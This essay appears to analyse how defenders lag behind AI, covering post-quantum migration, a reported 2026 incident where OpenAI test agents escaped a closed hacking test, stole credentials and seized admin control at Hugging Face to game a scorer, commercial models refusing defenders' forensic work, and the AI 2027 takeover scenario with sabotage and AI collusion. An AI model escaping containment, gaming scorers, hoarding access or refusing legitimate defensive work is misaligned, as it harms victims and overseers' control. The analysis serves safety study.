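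Later work on the new standards gives his exception a little more weight. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, one of which describes a better way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic still said it had become somewhat less confident in the long-run security of the two standards.

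An institution that takes until 2035 to adopt ML-KEM might therefore have to replace it soon afterwards. Vought tells agencies to build systems that let an administrator change the algorithm in a settings file, without waiting for new software. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also treats this ability as part of the migration. Agencies can also use a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both, but Vought warns that hybrids are complicated and take a lot of work.

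### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to list their public-key algorithms, identify equipment they can't patch, and remove several methods the government doesn't approve. It did not say anyone had broken those methods. For systems that can't change yet, it suggested RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit key as a stopgap.

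Eight large technology companies endorsed faster migration the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). On 3 December Whitehouse confirmed for Britain that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

In a second joint statement, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies behind the discoveries. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The findings are unrelated to the lattice papers of 30 November.

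Both companies had expected their migration to take several more years. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. That is at least three and a half years before the US deadline for the most important civilian systems. The two companies know more than almost anyone about how serious the weaknesses are, so their haste might be a bad sign. But they would have reason to hurry anyway, because they have unusually valuable secrets and plenty of engineers. The NCSC, which learned of the discovery through classified channels, kept its 2030 deadline and insisted only that the deadline was not optional.

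### Whether secrecy buys enough time

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. In Mosca's terms, they are trying to increase z. Each year this delays an attacker protects a year's worth of the grid operator's messages, the same amount as finishing the migration a year sooner would.

It is hard to judge how long the secret will last. Two companies reached their results separately, which suggests that a third with a similar model could do the same, though the two haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. In software security, people using open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in a little under five months. If cryptography followed the same pattern, defenders would have less than a year even with a model that took twice as long to match, and the most important government systems need four years to replace their cryptography.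 But a rival would also have to work out which algorithm to attack and then turn a mathematical weakness into a practical method, and either step might take years.

Secrecy has drawbacks for defenders too. A hospital with 30 systems to migrate would like to start with those that use the weakest algorithm, but it doesn't know which one that is. It can only follow the general advice and replace everything, in an order that may be wrong. Silence also encourages rumours. In the two weeks before Anthropic published its lattice papers, people on social media falsely claimed that someone had broken RSA.

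The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts this kind of caution but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories, so slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She also thinks people should trust a cryptosystem because it has survived serious attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such a company have long held the same view about testing.

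Her argument is less convincing if the laboratories are far ahead of everyone else, because their research then creates a dangerous secret earlier than it would otherwise exist, and a thief or careless employee could release it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they would have to keep the secret for most of the years that migration takes.

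Goldwasser's case is stronger when the threat is a rogue AI. A rogue copy of an unreleased model could find the weaknesses itself, as it could with software flaws, so withholding the methods would not slow it. If the developers had never tested the model's cryptographic ability, it would have been just as capable, and nobody would have known to replace the weakened cryptography quickly.

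## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to be closed. They reached the internet anyway and entered Hugging Face's systems to try to pass the test. Nobody had authorised this, and for more than a week nobody at OpenAI knew about it. During that time the agents were a rogue AI with a very narrow aim.

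Rob Lee, who helped write a post-mortem for security chiefs, says in an article for the training organisation SANS that earlier AI attacks involved a person at some stage and this one did not. Both companies have published detailed timelines, so it is possible to measure how long each took to respond.

### Two response times

The times below come from OpenAI's August technical report and from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

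| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face could reconstruct, on another company's computers |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run commands on its servers |
| 12 July, 17:28 | Agents copy a private test dataset back to OpenAI's systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
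| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face cut the agents off about 58 hours after they first took its data. It wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday the 13th, the agents were inside for at least 43 hours before anyone noticed, and Hugging Face then shut them out within 14 hours.

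| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| From first data taken to noticing | At least 43 hours | 8 days 7 hours |
| From noticing to acting against the agents | At most 14 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Total | 2.4 days | 8.5 days |

OpenAI took about three and a half times as long as Hugging Face, entirely because it took longer to notice. Once it had an alert, it may well have moved faster than Hugging Face. But its alert was about the agents' later activity against OpenAI's own research systems, not the attack on Hugging Face.

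OpenAI learned of its role in that attack almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials it had found among the agents' files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own agents.

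Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own network, but only OpenAI could switch them off, so even an immediate response would have protected only Hugging Face. The agents carried on for another six days, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

It also took a week after the break-in ended to discover who was behind it. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. If tensions had been higher that week, governments could have blamed the wrong country before OpenAI investigated.

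### Why Hugging Face lost a weekend

On Saturday 11 July, the agents made 7,677 of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions, more than five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). According to Willison's timeline, they went from their first commands on one server to administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours. To prevent that, somebody at Hugging Face would have had to notice and act by the early hours of Sunday.

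Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings in time. According to noze's summary of the company's 27 July technical timeline, these alerts did not get the high priority they should have had, and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Lee adds that many were weak signs of someone probing the network, each too minor to escalate.

Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the model with linking the signals that exposed the break-in. This came too late to protect the data that the agents were after, which they had copied about 21 hours before Hugging Face cut them off. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that serious alerts had not reliably reached anyone at weekends.

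Better AI for the later stages would have helped little. If the company had done everything after Sunday midnight instantly, its total response would have been only about 1.3 times as fast. The same 1/s limit applies to people who check an AI's work. An alert that got someone's attention sooner might have saved more than a day.

The post-mortem that Lee helped to write also recommends decoys, such as fake passwords and fake servers that no employee has reason to use. Agents have trouble telling these from real ones, and anyone who uses one is almost certainly an intruder, so a decoy can turn a weak signal into an alert that justifies waking someone. The post-mortem also recommends authorizing named people in advance to shut an agent down.

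### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had better models than Hugging Face and more people who understood them, and it had seen signs of trouble well before July.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent swapping messages with other agents through an internal software service, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, monitoring software flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service they had been using for messages, and responders found signs that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

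Stopping the test for good on 27 June would probably have prevented the break-in two weeks later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages, although colleagues had seen some in May. The signals were probably also easier to explain away because this was a hacking test, in which staff would expect to see agents attacking software.

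Most of this was slow response, but adoption lag played a part too. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its agents' written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI perhaps has the shortest adoption lag of any company in the world, yet it had mainly used these monitors on its own employees' coding agents rather than on research tests, where they were most needed.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI's researchers used what they learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so catching the same agents again is an easy test of them. The claim also assumes that the staff who received the alert would have stopped the test, which staff did not do in June.

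The agents also did damage in the hours after the alert on 19 July. At 14:43, less than three hours after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 16:48 they created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. By the end of the clean-up, responders had removed 22 such accounts.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. This rule is useful because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, whereas in June the test continued. On 19 July, it would have meant a pause by about 13:00, before the agents reached the secrets. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

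### What AI did for the investigation

After a break-in, a company has to find out which passwords the intruder took so that it can replace them. At one minute for each of the 17,600 actions in the log, one person would need about 293 hours to read it, and ten people would need nearly four working days. Hugging Face finished the work in hours by giving the log to AI agents, which rebuilt the sequence of events and separated real damage from false trails.

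The attacking agents had also encoded part of the log, which made it unreadable at first. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and decoding the log recovered the rest. If Hugging Face had stopped after the simple search, it would have left three quarters of the stolen credentials working.

Immersive Labs' *The robot did it*, a blog post from a company that sells security training, points out that the AI's success was in forensics. It read a long log quickly after the compromise, which doesn't show that defenders needed AI to stop the attack. That is a fair objection to the more dramatic accounts, though it leaves out the AI that linked the alerts. But that system took most of a weekend, and people might have done as well if the alerts had reached them on Saturday.

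AI analysis didn't remove all the uncertainty either. The attackers had left test code across the network that looked just like real tools for hiding an intruder. Hugging Face couldn't be sure which was which, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

### Models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, which refused much of it. The company had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

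The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Running it locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log within the company. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the investigation with this model.

Other defenders have had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to help a team with its own security work.

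Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need one. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities.

There are good reasons for the safeguards, however, and the company wrote that its experience was not an argument against them. Somebody who asks how a piece of malicious code works may be cleaning up after an attack or preparing one, and the useful answer is often the same, so a supplier that answered everyone would help some criminals commit break-ins as well as helping some hospitals investigate them. The attacking models were also running with reduced safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions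 and software it uses in its commercial products can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during this test. The safeguards therefore restricted the defenders while the attacking models ran largely without them, which is more a reason to change where developers apply safeguards than to abolish them.

When a model refuses to help a defender, the harm depends on which other models the defender can use. In July, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tests, which made them 2 to 3.4 times less capable at the rounded doubling time. Such a model was enough for Hugging Face to read its logs, but finding an unknown flaw before the attacker does might take the best model.

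The fallback also requires hardware and people who can run it. Hugging Face works with open models every day and could get one running during an emergency. A small hospital probably couldn't. One reader of the disclosure asked whether companies without the hardware could do anything useful, and another replied that four small desktop machines would be enough. But an institution would still have to buy the machines and learn to use them before an attack, so one with a long procurement cycle would need to start well in advance.

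Suppliers could instead verify defenders and relax the safeguards for them, much as Anthropic vetted organisations before admitting them to Project Glasswing. This would work only if verification happened before an attack, since defenders would not want to spend time applying for access during one. Attackers would also have reason to steal verified accounts. The agents in this incident relied heavily on other people's leaked credentials, and a rogue AI that took over a verified account would gain the defender's tools as well as its network. A supplier could limit the damage by letting such accounts analyse attacks but not build them, though the two are often hard to separate.

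### An attacker that no defender could buy

Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work in teams. It seems to be the model whose training Willison dates to 11 June, exactly a month before it got into Hugging Face. Purchasing reform could not have given the defenders an equal model, because OpenAI wasn't selling one.

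Adoption lag is usually counted from the day a model goes on sale. Against a model inside a laboratory, the defender is further behind than that. If the developer has had a model for R months before releasing anything as good, and the institution adopts new models L months after release, the gap with a doubling time of D is

2^((R + L)/D)

If R is three months and D is four months, an institution that buys every model on the day it is released is still behind by a factor of 1.7. For an institution with an 18-month lag, adding R raises the factor from 23 to 38.

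This gap may not have mattered much in July. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. A GPT-5.6 agent repeated one of the break-in methods on a different Hugging Face server, and others copied private data. Hugging Face still got the intruders out with the help of an older open-weight model, because it owned the network and could cut the connection. A defender can do this without being as clever as the attacker, but it has to know it is being attacked.

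Developers are in the best position to close the gap because only they have the new model. OpenAI now uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems. Lending unreleased models to outside defenders would shorten R for those defenders, but it would also give more people access to models whose behaviour nobody yet understands well. A model like this one, which attacked its own developer's network, would be a poor choice for lending.

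### Agents that wanted to pass a test

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' motives. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI. In a summary of their investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it. Hugging Face had assumed instead that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers.

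About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators told her that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

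The agents were not trying to take permanent control of anything, so their defeat is only limited evidence about a rogue AI that was. They edited records to fool the scorer, but OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A Hugging Face engineer told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it asked only for a simulation. Hugging Face might have needed much longer than 58 hours to find an AI that wanted to stay hidden, and one that wanted to do damage might have left the company much less to rebuild from.

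The agents also stayed on OpenAI's computers, so ending the tests stopped them. If they had copied themselves elsewhere, the response would have continued beyond OpenAI's five and a half hours.

The agents' narrow aim is only partly reassuring. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Agents that gained power did so only to get a better score, but they still ended up with administrator control at two companies. Some also noticed that they were probably exceeding their instructions and went ahead.

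Both companies were also better prepared than most institutions. A water company, for example, has no AI researchers to call in. But neither company had dealt with an attack like this before, and both have since made changes that should help them respond faster to the next one.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators agreed that it was a major warning and thought it might be the last one. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed its largest training runs. After each of the smaller warnings in May, June and early July, it had let the tests continue or restarted them within days.

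## The AI 2027 scenario and how large a lead defenders can survive

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not much more capable than the models the company could buy, and cutting off their network access was enough to remove them. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task, would be a far harder opponent. It doesn't exist yet, so people use scenarios to argue about it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how an American company might build a superintelligence and lose control of it. In one ending the AI takes over, and in the other people slow down and stay in control.

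The title *AI 2027* makes the forecast sound firmer than it was. Its five authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the five, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be.

### How the AI takes control

In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain stays three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It uses its AI mainly for AI research and keeps its best models to itself. In early 2027, China steals a model called Agent-2, which helps the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, stay only about two months behind.

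In AI 2027, governments adopt AI slowly. The Pentagon starts buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but its procurement process delays the work. Britain's AI institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public releases as deployment, so the institute knows nothing about the newest ones. In July 2027, other American companies release models nearly as good as the ones OpenBrain had in January, and ask for regulations to slow OpenBrain down. The President sides with OpenBrain, and officials later plan how they could seize the competitors' data centres and give them to it.

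By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and secretly works against the company. An older model, Agent-3, helps expose it. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some safety research, as if they had been using some of their ability to sabotage it. Somebody leaks a memo about this to the press. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind, so the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

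Faster procurement would not have changed the vote, because the defenders already had what they needed by then. An older AI tool had detected the danger, and officials had agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. By December, Agent-5 is advising cabinet members and generals, and *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which people could have kept control. In 2028, DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, reaches a secret agreement with Agent-5. Each persuades its own country to build vast numbers of robots and weapons. The two AIs then propose a peace deal in which a shared successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the few survivors.

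### Why Buterin thinks defenders would improve too

In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He sets aside the questions of when superintelligence will arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default.

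Buterin's biological example concerns R0, the average number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4. He thinks immediately telling people they are infected, so they can isolate, would cut it by another factor of 3, and mildly boosting the immune system of the airways would cut it by another 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20.

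He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Textbooks usually give measles an R0 of 12 to 18, so after a tenfold cut each case would still cause 1.2 to 1.8 others, and his claim holds only near the top of his range.

The estimate also assumes that the defences are nearly everywhere. If c is the share of infections that would otherwise happen in places with all three defences, the overall cut is

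1 / (1 − c + c/18)

| Share of infections covered | Overall cut in transmission |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 6.7 times |
| 99% | 15 times |
| 100% | 18 times |

Measles would still spread at 90% coverage. A country that fitted every hospital and office but no homes or buses would get only a small part of the benefit.

Detection might need much less equipment. Buterin wants sensors that, unlike the common PCR test, can detect genetic sequences nobody has seen before. A few of these in each large city might reveal an infection meant to reach almost everyone unnoticed.

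He accepts that these measures would not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). A biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks an AI that already had a lot of power might not risk an attack that could partly fail. Kokotajlo agrees that real events would probably be messier than the story, but still expects the AI to win.

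Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most experts. An AI bug finder available only to attackers would find many flaws. But once developers have equally good ones, they can check their code before releasing it, and he expects very few flaws to remain in the small amount of code that protects critical systems. He bases this partly on a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which is weak evidence because he took it from an AI-generated survey.

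Project Glasswing supports his view that AI can find the flaws, but its growing backlog suggests the transition could be slow. Checking new code before release also doesn't fix flaws in equipment already in use, such as a ten-year-old pump controller.

Buterin suggests protecting people from AI persuasion by giving them an AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests. Somebody talking to a superhuman persuader would then have help analysing the conversation from an AI that was only slightly less capable. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for rumours and suspicious links. Buterin doubts that everyone could have their own defensive AI in time, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

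That would be a much smaller job than refitting a country's buildings. But an analyser may not suit the danger in the scenario, where Agent-5 wins trust mainly by giving excellent advice. "AI 2027" says its plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The analyser would have to find a hidden motive behind good advice, which is harder than catching a lie.

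Buterin sets three preconditions for this. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The AI must not be able to hack everybody's defences at once. It also must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare a defence.

He thinks the first of these could go either way, and purchasing decisions will affect it. Government-wide contracts get AI to agencies sooner, but if every police force and hospital ends up with the same model and it is misaligned, it could disable them all.

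### Whether six months is too long

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) comments on Buterin's essay. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could deploy the defences quickly enough. But he thinks a six-month lead is probably too large for the defenders to survive, because the stronger AI might devise an attack they hadn't considered or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier.

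The difference between three months and six seems small at today's pace. In the story, however, AI speeds up AI research, and by June 2027 overall progress is about five times as fast as it would be without AI's help. If progress became five times as fast as now, the doubling time would fall from four months to 0.8, and the usual lag formula would give much larger gaps:

| Lead | Gap at today's pace | Gap at five times the pace |
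|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 13 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 181 |

These factors measure task length rather than power, but they show why a lead that defenders could survive in 2026 might be fatal when progress is very fast.

Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month delay seems fine, because an attacker would also need years to build physical infrastructure and take over. Suppose the attacker needs T months between reaching a dangerous level of ability and striking, the defenders reach the same level L months later, and they then need P months to deploy their defences. They are ready in time if

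L + P < T

In the scenario, about 31 months pass between Agent-5's arrival in November 2027 and the attack in mid-2030. Defenders six months behind would have about 25 months to install filters and sensors. They would have longer if they started before they had the AI, which is possible because filters and ultraviolet lamps are already on sale. If physical technology spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in "AI as Normal Technology", T might be much longer than 31 months, but P would be longer too.

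Davidson's argument is much better for physical attacks than for political ones. Agent-5 gains the government's trust within about two months, and then people help it build the factories. A trustworthy rival that arrived six months later, in May 2028, would find officials who already relied on Agent-5 and saw no reason to prepare for an attack. The defenders would have plenty of time to install filters but might not get the permission or money.

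### Who would build the defences

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised a different problem in the comments. Buterin's defences depend on advanced technology that the best AIs would develop, and in the scenario those AIs are all allied against people. They could deliberately fail to invent a defence that would stop their takeover, or produce a version that didn't work.

For the same reason, Kokotajlo thinks cures for ageing are compatible with human defeat. He imagines that by 2028 the leading companies have bought, outcompeted or merged with most of their rivals, so nearly all the new medicine comes from misaligned AIs. When Buterin proposes an analyser slightly less capable than the persuader, Kokotajlo answers that nobody would have a trustworthy one. DeepCent might have a capable enough AI, but that AI would also be misaligned, and American leaders would have no reason to trust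 it anyway.

More companies would help only if they didn't all make the same mistake. If each of n developers has an independent chance p of producing a trustworthy AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If five developers each have an independent one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. But Demski points out that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 20%, however many companies there were.

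Davidson thinks an AI that sabotaged defensive research would risk getting caught. Employees could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare its answer with a separate list from human experts. If the AI had left out a great idea that the experts included, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect only the ones that threatened it. People would disagree about whether this was sabotage or just different priorities, as they do about a company's choices.

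Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought that pressure from the whole company would substantially affect its AIs. Kokotajlo accepted that this differed from the situation he had in mind, in which the leaders trust the AI and only a few junior employees are worried.

Comparing lists works only if the experts can recognise a good idea, which gets harder as the AI gets further ahead of them. Checking finished equipment would be easier. One reader suggested that an AI might sell filters that stop every virus except its own, but the simplest of Buterin's defences are the hardest to sabotage in this way. An ordinary air filter traps particles whatever they contain, and an engineer can test it without AI. Sabotaging a vaccine or a genetic sensor would be much easier.

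The commenters also disagreed about whether misaligned AIs would work together. Finnveden expected them to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people, since a single defector could expose the rest. People could reward it through courts and contracts that they already respect. Finnveden favoured trying such deals, but he put the chance of people making a credible offer of a large share of future resources below 50%, even if that offer would prevent a takeover. He also thought people would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others.

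Much of this dispute depends on how large the lead is, how many independent developers there are, how trustworthy the second-best AI is, and how long it takes to install physical defences. In late 2026 the lead looks no larger than in *AI 2027*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the head of Anthropic as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Several American developers also remain independent of one another.

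That could change if AI takes over more of AI research. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI speeds up its search for better algorithms 25-fold in August 2027, while DeepCent's AI provides a 10-fold speedup, so a small lead tends to grow.

Close competition keeps the lead small, but it leaves each company less time for safety work. Kokotajlo expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, although he thinks defenders can be at most three months behind. If so, the trustworthy AI would usually be too far behind for defenders to rely on, unless the other companies slowed down too.

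### Building defences before they are needed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for many years, doubts that people would build the defences in time even if they could. Some people had developed delusions while talking to chatbots, and he asked anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk those people out of them. He hadn't yet read Buterin's essay when he asked this. He added that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

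Exceptions such as the post-quantum standards and Project Glasswing exist, but in both cases people developed the defence early and then took a long time to install it. Yudkowsky may therefore be too pessimistic about inventing defences but roughly right about deploying them, and Buterin's case depends mostly on deployment.

Buterin concludes that people should make the world harder to attack ("armor the sheep") rather than rely on one dominant power to find every threat ("hunt down all the wolves"). Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is practical. But societies catch murderers because they can't give everybody body armour, and he thinks superintelligence is similar. He thinks weaker AIs might be misaligned without disaster, but the most powerful ones must be aligned.

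Buterin's argument about deterrence only requires armour to make the outcome of a war uncertain enough that the AI decides not to attack. This might work against an AI that had a comfortable position to lose, but it would work less well against one that expected people to shut it down soon.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, in which misaligned AIs win political leaders' trust but still can't take over. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who built the analysers, because nobody could build them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining the effort. With input from Buterin and others, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, has published two scenarios that run to 2035. One follows d/acc, Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technology and spread it widely. The institute offers both as starting points for criticism,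 not as predictions.

### Slowing the frontier

Defenders could also gain time if AI developers slowed down. If frontier progress went half as fast, the doubling time would rise from four months to eight, and an agency 18 months behind would face a gap of about 5-fold instead of 23-fold. The agency could get the same result by halving its own lag, but a slower frontier would help every institution, including those that never reform their purchasing.

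Buterin and Kokotajlo do agree that delaying superintelligence would help. Buterin thinks it would be less dangerous in 10 years than in 3, and less dangerous still in 30, and he suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says that delay would give society more time to prepare. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wants an international agreement to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

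Companies have so far taken much smaller steps. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision.

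Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because the company's other research continues. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Three days of progress would change the gap between an institution and the frontier by less than 2%, so the delay gives hospitals and ministries almost no extra time.

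It may still be worthwhile, because Anthropic meant it to improve one particular model. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 keeps China close behind and makes the Americans afraid to slow down. Better protection for the weights could prevent a similar theft, and six more weeks of alignment work could make the second-best AI, or the best one, somewhat more trustworthy. Lifland's estimate measures neither benefit.

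Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment, and its chief executive wants legislation that would require 60 to 90 days. Lifland finds this more promising because it slows the process by which AI improves AI:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
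| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Even five months is much shorter than a US agency's budget process, so an institution would benefit only if it had already started preparing.

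Lifland therefore thinks that many years are needed. The American lead over China is far shorter, so he wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports a slower pace but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also expects well-made AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, a pause would deprive defenders of useful new tools, although those furthest behind could use the pause to adopt existing ones.

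Others think there is very little time left for either approach. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. Few institutions could finish a procurement cycle in that time.

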